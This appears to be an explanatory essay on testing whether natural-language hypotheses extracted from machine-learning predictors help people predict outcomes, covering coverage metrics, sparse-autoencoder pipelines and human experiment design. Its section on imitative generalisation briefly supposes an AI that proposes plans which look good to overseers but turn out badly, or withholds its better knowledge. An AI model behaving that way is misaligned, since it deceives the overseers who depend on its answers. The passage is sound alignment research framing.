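# Human teachability as a test of whether extracted hypotheses carry a model's knowledge

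## What does it mean to test a hypothesis by teaching it to people?

Machine learning models now predict many outcomes more accurately than people do. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a methods lecture for the National Bureau of Economic Research, give the example of pretrial release. Judges see the defendant in person, but an algorithm with only the recorded data predicts more accurately who will flee or be re-arrested. A model stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so economists and computer scientists have built methods that turn part of this knowledge into short sentences. One way to test whether the sentences capture any of the model's knowledge is to teach them to people and see whether those people then predict better.

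Suppose a news site tests two headlines for the same story by showing each to half of its readers and recording which gets more clicks. A network trained on thousands of such pairs predicts the winner in new pairs more often than people who read the same headlines. An extraction method analyzes the network's predictions and returns a list of statements, including "the winning headline withholds a key detail". An editor may well find that plausible, but it's still unclear whether the list contains what the network learned or only newsroom folklore that correlates with clicks.

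The network in this story is the *predictor*: the trained model whose knowledge somebody wants to put into words. Each statement on the list is a *hypothesis*. It names a feature of the items and says which outcome the feature points to. Dell and Rambachan write a hypothesis as a function *h* that gives every item *x* a number, often simply 1 if the item has the feature and 0 if it does not. Somebody has to supply those ones and zeros. No spreadsheet has a column for "withholds a key detail", so a person or a language model must read each headline and decide, and that reader is the *checker*. (Two checkers may well disagree about which details are key.)

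The *coverage* of a list of hypotheses is how much of the predictor's advantage over a naive guess the hypotheses reproduce, calculated from the checker's marks. In the human test, people pick winners unaided, read the same hypotheses, and then pick winners among new pairs. The *human gain* is the rise in their accuracy.

### How a method gets from a predictor to a sentence

Many extraction methods share a structure that Dell and Rambachan divide into four stages. The first stage gives every item a score, such as the predictor's estimate of how well a headline will do. The second contrasts high-scoring items with low-scoring ones. In the third, an interpreter, either a person or a language model, names the difference. The fourth checks whether the named feature is associated with the outcome in data the earlier stages didn't use.

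Their fullest example is a study of judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, by the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan, who trained a network to predict from a mug shot alone whether the judge would detain the defendant. Two real faces with different scores also differ in age, hair and lighting, so Ludwig and Mullainathan used a generative model to alter one face step by step until its predicted risk of detention rose. People who compared the faces before and after said the difference was grooming, and that well-groomed defendants seemed less likely to end up in jail. New raters then judged grooming in photographs that had not been used to find this pattern. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best-groomed and worst-groomed quarters, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offences.

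Headlines need a different second stage. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear case of anyone morphing text along a predictor's score in this way, so methods for text contrast real items instead. Some compare items from the two ends of the predictor's scale. Others use a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns a text's numerical representation into many features, each meant to track one concept and only a few active at once. These methods compare texts where a feature is strongly active with texts where it is inactive. A language model usually names the differences, producing many candidates. One pipeline produced 3,296 candidate hypotheses, of which 13 survived a correction for the number of tests.

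The fourth stage does not test whether people can use a hypothesis. It treats the hypothesis as a variable in a statistical model, where the checker fills in its values and a regression sets its weight. Yet one reason Dell and Rambachan give for wanting readable hypotheses is that people can communicate them, teach them and build on them. Whether people can do so with a particular list is an empirical question. Another of their examples, a study by Baron and colleagues of child protection investigators in Michigan, comes close to testing this. A language model read the investigators' case notes and named five themes, and the better investigators recorded evidence of adequate care more often, by 10.1 percentage points. Dell and Rambachan leave for later work the question of whether weaker investigators would decide better if they were trained to look for evidence in the family's favour.

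### Predicting the world and predicting the model

Someone who has read a hypothesis could use it to predict what will happen or to predict what the model will say. These tasks are easy to confuse because a good model is usually right, but scores on them can differ a great deal. Suppose a model picks the winning headline in 70 out of 100 pairs. A reader who had learned to copy the model perfectly would also pick 70 winners, and would agree with it on all 100 pairs. A second reader might also pick 70 winners, but by using a rule of thumb that the model doesn't use. If this reader's mistakes were independent of the model's, the two would agree on only about 58 pairs.

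The mug-shot study includes a measurement of each kind. The 5.5-point figure is about real detention decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan also measured how much of the network's output the named features explain. Grooming, heavy-facedness (a second feature they found the same way, with heavy-faced defendants faring better) and all the previously known facial features together explained 27% of the variation in that output. So a feature can be reliably linked to the outcome even when the named features leave most of the variation in the predictor's output unexplained.

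Studies of explanations have often tested how well people understand the model. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes several. In one, Lakkaraju and colleagues showed people the same sort of classifier as a "decision set" or a "decision list", two ways of laying out if-then rules, and asked where its decision boundaries lay. People who read the sets answered faster and more accurately. In another, Lim and colleagues found that people understood a system better when told why it had acted than when told why it had not acted otherwise. These results show how readers use an explanation and that its layout matters. The teaching test instead measures how well people predict outcomes in the world, which these studies do not show, since a person can perfectly understand a system that is wrong.

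### Michie's three grades

The idea of grading a learning system by what it can teach goes back to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence. Muggleton and colleagues report that Michie set out three criteria in 1988. A system meets the *weak* criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. The *strong* criterion also requires it to state its hypotheses in symbolic form. The *ultra-strong* criterion requires it to teach the hypothesis to a human, who must then perform better than a human who has only studied the training data.

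That last comparison is demanding because Michie's pupil has to beat someone who has seen the examples and had a chance to work out the pattern alone. The human gain in the headline case, by contrast, is measured against the same people's performance before they had any help. On Michie's scale, the click predictor alone is a weak learner. Adding the list of statements brings it close to a strong one, but English sentences are less precise than the logical rules that researchers in this tradition mostly use and, unlike those rules, need a checker.

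Michie's own work at the time shows why he was interested in teaching. Programmers had computed complete tables for certain chess endgames, which let a machine look up the best move in any position. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, a report to the US Army Research Institute, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wanted to extract concepts from such tables and find machine methods for teaching them to human experts. People learned rather little from the tables alone. A. J. Roycroft, an endgame specialist, had unlimited access to the table for two bishops against a knight and then played ten test positions against it. He won seven and abandoned two, and an error in copying a move to the board spoiled the tenth. For the harder ending of a queen against two bishops, the project sent thirteen chess experts a flawless 71-move win and asked them to describe its phases. Only three replied.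 One gave a long analysis but doubted whether the phases it described were really there, adding, "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary."

A weakness of the human test is that a pattern someone invents for teaching may help a player even if nothing in the model corresponds to it.

Nearly thirty years passed before anyone documented a system that met the ultra-strong criterion. Muggleton and colleagues used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, and disguised the relation "grandparent" as invented chemistry so that students could not use what they already knew. They asked 22 students to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen tried to write it down, and one got it right. The other 21 students in the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 when applying the concept to new cases, and 5.24 after reading Metagol's rules. A second group of 21 read the rules without first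 trying to work them out and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower.

This is a large effect, but the task favoured it. The students already knew Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in, and the rules were exact, so anyone who followed them correctly got every answer right. A statement about headlines, by contrast, describes a tendency, so its reader has to judge whether it applies and how far to trust it when another statement on the list supports the opposite conclusion.

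Later trials show that teaching can also fail or do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai (2020) taught people machine-learned theories of simple two-person games. People did better with theories within a "cognitive window", roughly a limit on how much an explanation may require of its reader, than by teaching themselves. Theories outside the window left people significantly worse off than if they had learned alone. Human gain can therefore be negative, and coverage does not show when it is.

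Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the quantity at stake as a difference between two groups:

$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_h$$

Here $\tau_{ex}$ is the average performance on new cases of people who studied the machine's explanation, and $\tau_h$ is that of people who studied only the examples. A system can count as ultra-strong only if $\tau_{ex}$ is significantly higher than $\tau_h$ in statistical tests. Their own trial taught 144 people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in a circuit. One group learned alone, a second read explanations that language models had written from learned rules, and a third read short explanations by experts. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the project, had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates of earlier studies. In the trial,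 the three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on either of two related tasks. An exploratory analysis found that the experts' explanations helped people who had started out well, but the machine-written ones did not. Asking language models to judge explanations is much cheaper than recruiting 144 people, but here their favourable ratings did not mean that the explanations helped people learn.

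### Imitative generalisation

Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes came to a similar test through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They worried that a model with knowledge its overseers lack could suggest plans that look good to them but turn out badly. Asking the model questions is of limited help, because people can train it only on questions they can answer themselves. A model trained that way may learn to give the answer a human would give, even when its own knowledge supports a better one. Their proposal, *imitative generalisation*, tries to put what can be learned from the data into a form that people can use. Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed it in an interview with Filan (2021) as an addition to debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

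Take a set of labelled dog photographs, *D*, in which every husky happens to stand on snow, and a second, unlabelled set in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on *D* could learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". That rule fits *D* exactly as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", and it fails on the grass. Imitative generalisation searches for a text *z*, a set of instructions for labelling, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

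$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)$$

The first term measures how plausible people find *z* before they look at the data. The second adds up the probability people give to the correct label *y* for each labelled photograph *x* if they take *z* as true. The two husky rules tie on the second term, so the first term decides between them, and people find the rule about the wolf-like dog far more plausible than the one about white pixels. People then use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model trained to imitate their answers labels the rest.

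No group of people could rate every candidate text against every photograph, so models trained on samples of human judgements supply both terms during the search. The researchers must keep collecting fresh judgements as the search reaches candidates unlike those already judged, or the models' predictions will drift away from what people would say.

The proposal involves people because, if a model only wrote out its predictions with reasons and lost points for implausible reasons, nothing would tie those reasons to how it actually reaches its predictions. When the score depends on what people predict using the text, the text itself has to help them predict well. People also judge plausibility for a separate purpose, to reject rules like the one about snow that fit the data but would fail elsewhere.

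The argument applies only partly to the editor with the list of statements. In imitative generalisation the text replaces the network, so it does no harm if the text leads to the right labels in a different way. The editor is asking about one particular network, and a statement could help people even if that network never relied on it. The extraction recipe also trains a predictor first and looks for words afterwards, and it may involve people only at the end or not at all, while Christiano and Barnes use human predictions to guide the search from the start.

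Christiano and Barnes presented the scheme as a research proposal with serious open questions. One of them, which affects any method that produces only sentences, is how to convey knowledge that is hard to put into words. Explaining in words how to tell dog breeds apart is probably much harder than showing someone examples, and a worker who looks for features with names may do worse than one who relies on recognizing patterns without naming them. Christiano and Barnes considered adding diagrams to the text, or replacing most of it with a neural network whose parts have written labels. A list of statements about headlines has neither, so it will leave out whatever the click predictor has learned that can't readily be put into words.

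## How much of the model's signal do the hypotheses cover?

The hypotheses won't capture everything a predictor has learned, and coverage is an attempt to measure how much they do capture. A simpler check, which Dell and Rambachan call *validity*, comes first and tests each hypothesis separately. It compares the average outcome for items where the hypothesis applies with the average for items where it doesn't, using only items that played no part in generating the hypothesis.

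$$E[y \mid h(x)=1] - E[y \mid h(x)=0]$$

If headlines that withhold a key detail win 56% of their pairs and other headlines win 48%, the hypothesis has a validity of 8 percentage points.

A list of valid hypotheses can still capture little, because several of them may describe the same thing. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested 20 hypotheses about what goes with high or low star ratings in restaurant reviews. One hypothesis, about criticism of the staff's attitude, explained 50% of the variation in ratings by itself, as did another about specific instances of poor service. A third, about dissatisfaction with service, staff or management, explained 61%. These shares can't be added up because the hypotheses overlap. All 20 together explained about 76%.

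Coverage therefore treats the list as a whole. A regression predicts the outcome from the checker's marks for all the hypotheses at once, and its performance on held-out items goes into this formula:

$$C = \frac{\text{performance of hypotheses} - \text{naive performance}}{\text{performance of benchmark} - \text{naive performance}}$$

The benchmark is a flexible predictor that works from the items themselves. Suppose the click predictor picks the winning headline in 70% of pairs, the regression on the hypotheses picks it in 60%, and chance accuracy is 50%. The regression's 10-point advantage over chance is half the predictor's 20-point advantage, so coverage is 50%.

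The formula comes from economic theory, where Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan published it in 2022 as a measure of a theory's *completeness*. A theory of how people choose between gambles may predict badly because it leaves something out, or because the choices are partly random and nothing could predict them well. A machine learning algorithm trained on the same choices helps separate these cases by giving a rough estimate of how predictable the choices are. Later researchers applied the formula to a list of hypotheses instead of a theory.

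Coverage is only loosely a percentage. A good list of hypotheses could score above 100%, because the benchmark it has to beat is only the best predictor somebody has trained. The score falls below zero if the list predicts held-out items worse than the naive guess does.

### Explanations of inflation

During the inflation surge of 2021–22, Andre and colleagues asked households to explain in their own words what was driving inflation. People then coded every answer by hand as a diagram of causes, which produced 479 features. In a worked example, Dell and Rambachan examined how much of this hand coding a machine could recover from the raw text. They turned each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) and used a sparse autoencoder to split the embeddings into features. They kept about 20 features that predicted how much inflation the respondent expected, and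 had a language model name each one.

They set aside 589 of their 2,951 answers for the test. The table gives the R-squared on those 589, the share of the variation in people's expectations that each model accounts for. Every model also includes ten structured variables, the kind of data that already fits in a spreadsheet.

| Information used | Held-out R-squared | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data alone | 0.108 | 0% |
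| Structured data and 20 named concepts | 0.147 | 51% |
| Structured data and 20 autoencoder features | 0.167 | 77% |
| Structured data and 479 hand-coded features | 0.184 | 100% |

The naive model here is the one with structured data alone, and the benchmark is the hand-coding. For the named concepts, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.147-0.108}{0.184-0.108} = \frac{0.039}{0.076} \approx 51\%$$

and for the autoencoder features it gives 0.059/0.076, or 77% before rounding of the inputs. The concepts are names for those same 20 features. The 26 points between the two figures therefore disappear at the step from numbers to words.

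Bad wording may not explain the whole loss. An autoencoder feature can be slightly or strongly active, while a checker usually answers only yes or no. Movva and colleagues found a similar loss on restaurant reviews and suspected a mixture of imperfect feature names, checker mistakes and the coarseness of yes-or-no marks. A better checker or a one-to-five scale might recover part of the loss even if the wording of the hypotheses stayed the same.

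Coverage compares amounts of predictive power, and two sources can have similar amounts while containing different information. So the 51% also doesn't mean that the machine found half of what the human coders found. Some of the 20 concepts closely match the hand-coded categories, such as monetary policy, the energy crisis and supply chains. Others have no close match but still predict expectations, including explicit blame of President Biden (particularly by nickname), pipeline shutdowns and government "giveaways", and whatever they add to the R-squared counts towards the 51%.

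The choice of naive model also matters a great deal. Had the comparison started from an R-squared of zero, the result of guessing the average for everyone, the model with the named concepts would have scored 0.147/0.184, or 80%. Most of that would be credit for the structured data, which scores 59% by itself. Starting from the structured data is stricter and tells the reader more about what the text adds, but it leaves a small denominator. If the hand-coding had reached 0.174 on those 589 answers instead of 0.184, coverage would have been 59% with the same concepts, so the second digit of such figures is not very reliable.

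### From features to sentences

The inflation example uses HypotheSAEs, a method Movva and colleagues designed to find what in a text predicts an outcome. One of their tests used headlines from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors. For each article, they paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates, and the task was to tell which was which. They used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for tuning and 4,400 for the final test, with no headline in both the training and final test sets.

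First, a standard embedding model turns each headline into a list *e* of 1,536 numbers. The individual numbers mean nothing to a reader, so the sparse autoencoder re-expresses them as features *z* and tries to rebuild the original list from those:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* to make the rebuilt list ê as close to *e* as possible. TopK sets all but the *k* largest features to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative values. Because so few features can be active for each headline, each feature tends to represent something recognizable. Movva and colleagues trained one autoencoder with 256 features, at most 8 active at once, and another with 32 features, at most 4 active at once, for a total of 288 features. They trained both without the click data.

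The selection step uses clicks. For each pair, the method subtracts one headline's features from the other's. It then fits a regression that predicts the winner from the 288 differences. A penalty on coefficient size pushes many of the coefficients to exactly zero, and Movva and colleagues adjust it until 20 features remain.

To name each of these features, the language model GPT-4o reads ten texts in which the feature is strongly active and ten in which it is only weakly active, then proposes a concept that is present in the first group and absent from the second. It does this three times with different examples. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then marks whether each proposed concept is present in each of 200 texts, and the method keeps the concept whose marks best match the feature's activity. F1 measures this match by combining *precision* (how often the feature is active when the concept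 is present) with *recall* (how often the concept is present when the feature is active).

This last choice has a large effect. For the restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 features and compared the best-fitting names with the worst. The best set explained 76% of the variation in ratings and the worst set 61%, although both described the same features. For one feature, the best name was about disputes over billing or refunds and explained 10% of the variation. The worst was about the restaurant's attempts to respond to a complaint and explained 0.3%.

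Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much validity a feature can lose when somebody names it. Write *S(z)* for the gap in average outcome between texts where the feature is active and texts where it isn't, and *S(h)* for the same gap using the named concept, both taken as positive numbers. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

$$|S(h) - S(z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[h=0], \Pr[z=0])}$$

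If a name has recall and precision of 0.9, and the feature and the concept are each absent from 90% of texts, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A feature with a gap of 0.20 must then yield a hypothesis with a gap of at least 0.09. The guarantee weakens quickly as names become less accurate. The best names in the restaurant experiment had a median F1 of 0.79, and at that level of agreement the right-hand side is at least 0.21. Most of the gaps that Movva and colleagues report for headlines are between 0.1 and 0.2. The theorem explains why accurate names help, but at this level of agreement it guarantees nothing for effects of that size, so only a test on new items can establish that a particular name works.

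On the held-out headlines, the 20 hypotheses together reached an AUC of 0.693. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Three earlier methods reached 0.619, 0.646 and 0.660 on the same data. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, as did those describing situations that evoke embarrassment. Headlines that directly asked the reader a question got fewer, as did those about good works in a community. Each of the 15 statistically significant hypotheses was a weak predictor on its own, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58.

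Movva and colleagues also measured where predictive power was lost. For headlines, the largest drop, 0.08 in AUC, came between the embeddings and the full set of autoencoder features, before any features were named. They suspect that there were too few headlines to train a better autoencoder. If no later step recovered any of this loss, a regression on the raw embeddings must have scored at least about 0.77, which would put the coverage of the 20 hypotheses at around 70% or lower. For restaurant reviews, most of the loss came at the naming step, as with the inflation answers. For speeches from the US Congress, the only loss came from cutting 4,096 features to 20. So a low coverage score doesn't by itself mean that the predictor's knowledge is hard to put into words.

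### What moves the number

Baron and colleagues, in their study of child protection in Michigan, report the highest coverage among Dell and Rambachan's examples. They trained a predictor on embeddings of investigators' case notes to predict whether the investigator would open a case against the family. To find out what the text added, they grouped cases that looked equally risky in the administrative records and, within each group, picked out the notes with the highest and lowest predictions. The five themes that the language model named from these notes were:

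- corroborated harm or injury
- missing, ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse
- evidence that the child was well cared for
- an absent caregiver or unstable placement
- a caregiver who involved the child in something dangerous or exploitative

On held-out notes, the five themes captured about 84% of the predictor's advantage over chance, measured in AUC. If the predictor's AUC were 0.80, for example, the themes would reach about 0.75.

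The five themes about child protection do not necessarily do better than the 20 concepts about inflation, because the two results differ in baseline, benchmark and outcome. The naive model in Michigan is chance, so the themes get credit even for information that the administrative records also contain. The inflation concepts are compared with 479 features that people coded by hand, and the Michigan themes with a predictor built on embeddings. The 27% for mug shots uses yet another standard, the variation in the network's own output. The Michigan outcome is also a decision by the same investigator who wrote the notes. An investigator who is about to open a case has good reason to write down the bruises, which may make that decision unusually easy to summarize in a few themes.

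A stronger benchmark lowers coverage even if the list of hypotheses stays the same. On the headlines, an AUC of 0.693 is about 71% of the way from chance to a benchmark click predictor's 0.77, but only 64% of the way to 0.80. This drop is reasonable if coverage is meant to show how much remains to be found, but a coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the benchmark's performance appears with it.

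The checker can raise or lower coverage. An inaccurate checker lowers it by marking good hypotheses wrongly. Its errors need not cancel out, because neural networks do not in general give unbiased predictions from finite data, as Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out in a companion lecture, *Measurement with Validation Samples*. A capable checker can raise coverage by predicting the outcome itself. On the restaurant reviews, a rival method called HypoGeniC scored slightly higher than HypotheSAEs, with an R-squared of 0.775 against 0.755. One of its strongest hypotheses was that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which alone explained 67% of the variation in ratings. Movva and colleagues observe that this nearly restates the task. A language model that can recognize overall disappointment can more or less guess the rating, and the formula counts that skill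 as part of the hypothesis's coverage. "Mentions food poisoning" explains only 2% of the variation because few reviews mention it, but it is a far more specific finding.

The checker may also have seen the answers in training, because the Upworthy headlines and their click counts have been public since 2021. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue that when researchers use a language model to predict outcomes from text, their conclusions are valid only if there is no "training leakage", meaning overlap between the model's training data and the researchers' sample. Leakage is less likely to affect yes-or-no marks on one concept at a time than a direct prediction of the winner, but it is more likely to affect marks on a vague concept such as "evokes curiosity" than on "mentions a video".

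Longer lists of hypotheses usually cover more of the model's signal. In the congressional speeches, 20 features predicted less well than all 4,096, which Movva and colleagues took as a sign that there was more to discover. When they asked for 100 hypotheses, 33 were statistically significant, and 28 of these remained significant after they controlled for phrases that an earlier study had linked to each party. If coverage is the only aim, there is little reason to stop adding hypotheses as long as there is enough data to estimate their weights.

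### Selection among many candidates

Generating many candidates creates a different problem, because some will look valid by luck. Zhong and colleagues' pipeline narrowed 3,296 candidates to 13. A test at the usual 5% level would have passed about 165 even if none had any real connection to the outcome. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 3,296 candidates, each one passes only if the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference is below about 1.5 in 100,000.

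Movva and colleagues tested only 20 hypotheses on each dataset, so their significance threshold was 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and 15 of the 20 headline hypotheses met it. They had searched through many more features to find those 20, but the correction has to count only the tests on held-out items, because the search used only the training and tuning data. Dell and Rambachan compare this separation to a firewall. As long as nothing from the test set reaches the steps that generate hypotheses, it doesn't matter how researchers came up with the hypotheses. However, data held back for testing can't help to find hypotheses, which may lower coverage.

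If an editor keeps only the three hypotheses with the best test results, those three are probably somewhat worse than they look, because good luck on the test set helped them rank highest. A researcher who wants to teach the best few hypotheses to people could apply a statistical correction for this, and could also measure them again on a new set of items.

Corrections of this kind don't catch a pattern that is real in the data but doesn't hold anywhere else. In the congressional speeches, which date from 2005 to 2007, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" passed the Bonferroni correction and had the largest gap in favour of Republican speakers of any significant hypothesis on the HypotheSAEs list. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) found that the effect reverses in other sessions of Congress, because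 the phrase is more common in speeches by whichever party has the majority. Their system, ExperiGen, uses one language model to propose hypotheses and another to test them while controlling for other variables, and the first then revises its hypotheses based on the results. Data scientists who reviewed the output by hand judged fewer than 5% of its discoveries false, against 20–25% for earlier methods. A held-out set from the same two years has the same Republican majority as the training set, so "I ask unanimous consent" adds as much to coverage there as a lasting difference between the parties would.

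### No reader in the formula

All three quantities in the coverage formula come from statistical models. For HypotheSAEs, the regression adds up 20 weighted marks for each of thousands of pairs. An editor with the same list would have to judge the headlines and combine the marks in their head, without being given the weights, and might get tired or forget a mark. Coverage would be the same if the 20 hypotheses were translated into a language that only the checker could read, as long as the checker marked the headlines as before.

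People sometimes take part in these studies, but in other roles. In the mug-shot study, they served first as interpreters and then as checkers. Sengupta and colleagues asked professors to review 25 of ExperiGen's hypotheses about what makes an argument persuasive online. The professors rated 88% of them moderately or strongly novel and considered 70% worth pursuing as research. Nobody asked them to read the hypotheses and then predict which of two new arguments would change someone's mind.

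## How should the human experiment be built, and what counts as a pass?

A randomized experiment is the most direct way to find out whether a list of hypotheses helps people predict. For the headlines, researchers would recruit people and randomly assign them to read the hypotheses or not. Everyone would then pick the winner in a sample of held-out pairs, earning a small bonus for each correct pick as an incentive. The researchers would compare the two groups' average accuracy.

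Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, ran an experiment of this kind with 1,600 hotel reviews. Half came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers wrote the other half about hotel stays they had only imagined. A simple linear model told the two kinds apart 86% of the time. Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 480 people to six groups of 80. Five groups went through short tutorials, which used written guidelines, example reviews with the model's most important words highlighted, or both. The sixth had no training. Each person then judged 20 of the 320 reviews in the test set and earned $2.50 plus 5 cents for each correct answer. Accuracy after the tutorials was around 60%. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of them.

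Each person in this experiment saw a different random sample of reviews. If everyone had judged the same 20 reviews, a few that happened to suit the guidelines could have produced a gain that would disappear with a different 20.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but excluding people afterward can undo that. Lai and colleagues disqualified people who failed an attention check whose questions differed by group. If one group's questions are harder, the people who remain in that group will be more careful on average. It is safer to ask everyone the same questions before assigning them to groups.

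### Testing the same person twice

Researchers could instead test each person before and after reading the hypotheses. Each participant is then compared with themselves, so differences in skill add less noise. But nobody can unlearn a hypothesis, which is why Lai and colleagues used separate groups. The unaided test therefore has to come first, and by the second test people have had practice and may be tired. A simple before-and-after difference mixes these effects with the effect of the hypotheses.

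One remedy is a second group that takes both tests without help. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, used this design to study a skill that professionals say takes years to master. They showed 18 pictures of chicks' genitals to people with no experience and asked them to tell males from females. One group then spent about a minute reading where to look and what shape to look for, and its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The other group repeated the test without instructions, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 54%. Practice alone had not helped, so the effect of the instructions is the difference between the two groups' changes, about 28 points.

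By current standards, the study has weaknesses. The two groups came from different universities, so the instructions were not randomly assigned. Both tests also used the same pictures, which Biederman and Shiffrar had studied to help work out their rule. A stricter version would assign participants at random, use new pictures in the second test, and swap the order of the two picture sets for half of the participants, in case one set is easier.

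Some studies of AI advice ask for two answers on every item, one before the advice and one after. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) notes that this provides an unaided baseline but may make people less inclined to follow the machine, because they have just committed to an answer. The design suits hypotheses even less well. Advice about one headline pair is little help with the next, but a hypothesis applies to all of them, so only the first answer would be unaided.

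### In view or from memory

Keeping the hypotheses on the screen during the test shows whether people can use them as instructions, while removing them shows whether people have learned them. The ultra-strong criterion, as Ai and colleagues define it, requires removing them, because people must answer new cases "without further sight" of the explanation. Removing them is also necessary to support a claim that people now know something they didn't know before. Keeping them visible is enough if the hypotheses are meant for someone who can consult them while working, such as an editor.

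Memory can be an obstacle. In a pilot study by Lai and colleagues, people who had read the guidelines said there were too many to remember and asked to see them while judging the reviews. In a later experiment, the researchers gave people help during the test, and accuracy rose from about 60% to above 70%.

Better memory doesn't explain that rise, however, because the help marked the ten words in each review that mattered most to the model, in red if they pointed to a fake and in green if they pointed to a genuine review. A reader could compare the amounts of red and green and recover much of the model's answer without understanding anything about fake reviews. When the same words appeared in a single colour, accuracy was not significantly higher than with no help. A test that keeps the hypotheses in view should therefore show the same general list beside every item and nothing that the predictor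 has computed about that item.

*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) also used fake hotel reviews and combined a tutorial with help during the test. Participants answered ten questions, then later answered the same ten with explanations. This design requires fewer participants, but people might answer better on a second reading even without an explanation.

### Human gain and the share of the gap closed

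Write $a_0$ for people's unaided accuracy, $a_H$ for their accuracy with the hypotheses and $a_P$ for the predictor's accuracy on the same items. When the experiment uses separate groups, the accuracy of the group without hypotheses serves as $a_0$. Then

$$\text{human gain} = a_H - a_0, \qquad \text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{a_H - a_0}{a_P - a_0}$$

Suppose people pick the winning headline 55% of the time unaided and 62% of the time with the hypotheses, while the predictor is right 75% of the time. The hypotheses then close 7 points of the 20-point gap between unaided people and the predictor, or 35%.

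The second formula is the coverage formula with unaided people in place of the naive guess, and it needs the same care when the denominator is small. If the predictor were right only 60% of the time, the gap would be 5 points, so a gain of 2 points would close 40% of it, and a group that did slightly better by chance could close all of it.

The share can exceed 100%. Biederman and Shiffrar also tested five professional chick sexers, who scored 72% on the 18 pictures. If the professionals are treated as the predictor, the instructions closed about 200% of the gap. Professionals reach 99% on live birds, so the novices had not overtaken them at the job itself. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult cases, and a professional with a live chick can squeeze it gently to get a better view. The share is only meaningful if the predictor's score on the test items reflects what it can normally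 do.

### How many people to recruit

A gain of a few points is hard to distinguish from luck. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the gain the researchers want to detect and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual scores. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it exists.

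Suppose each person answers 14 yes/no questions and everyone is equally skilled, with accuracy not far above 50%. Scores then differ only through luck, and their variance is about 0.25/14, or 0.018. To detect a gain of 5 points, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.0179}{0.05^2} \approx 112$$

Real people also differ in skill, which widens the spread of scores and raises the number of participants needed. Based on pilot studies, *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) treated a 10-point difference in accuracy as half a standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 20 points between people.

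| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | People per group for a 5-point gain | People per group for a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points (luck alone) | 112 | 28 |
| 16 points (luck and moderate differences in skill) | 170 | 43 |
| 20 points | 251 | 63 |

The middle row assumes that people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Asking each person more questions would reduce the spread that comes from luck, but with these differences in skill, detecting a 5-point gain would take 63 people per group even with unlimited questions. Treating 112 people's 14 answers each as 1,568 independent observations would also be a mistake, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get others right. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends mixed-effects models, which account for such differences between people. It reviewed studies that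 use human ratings to evaluate language technology and concluded that many are too small, especially to detect effects of about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

*Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recruited 60 people, enough for at most two groups of 30. Groups of that size would have 80% power only for gains of about 10 points or more, even if everyone were equally skilled. Even 112 people per group would leave the size of an effect quite uncertain. If they showed a gain of 7 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.5 to 10.5 points. For a gap of 20 points, that means the share closed could be between about 17% and 53%.

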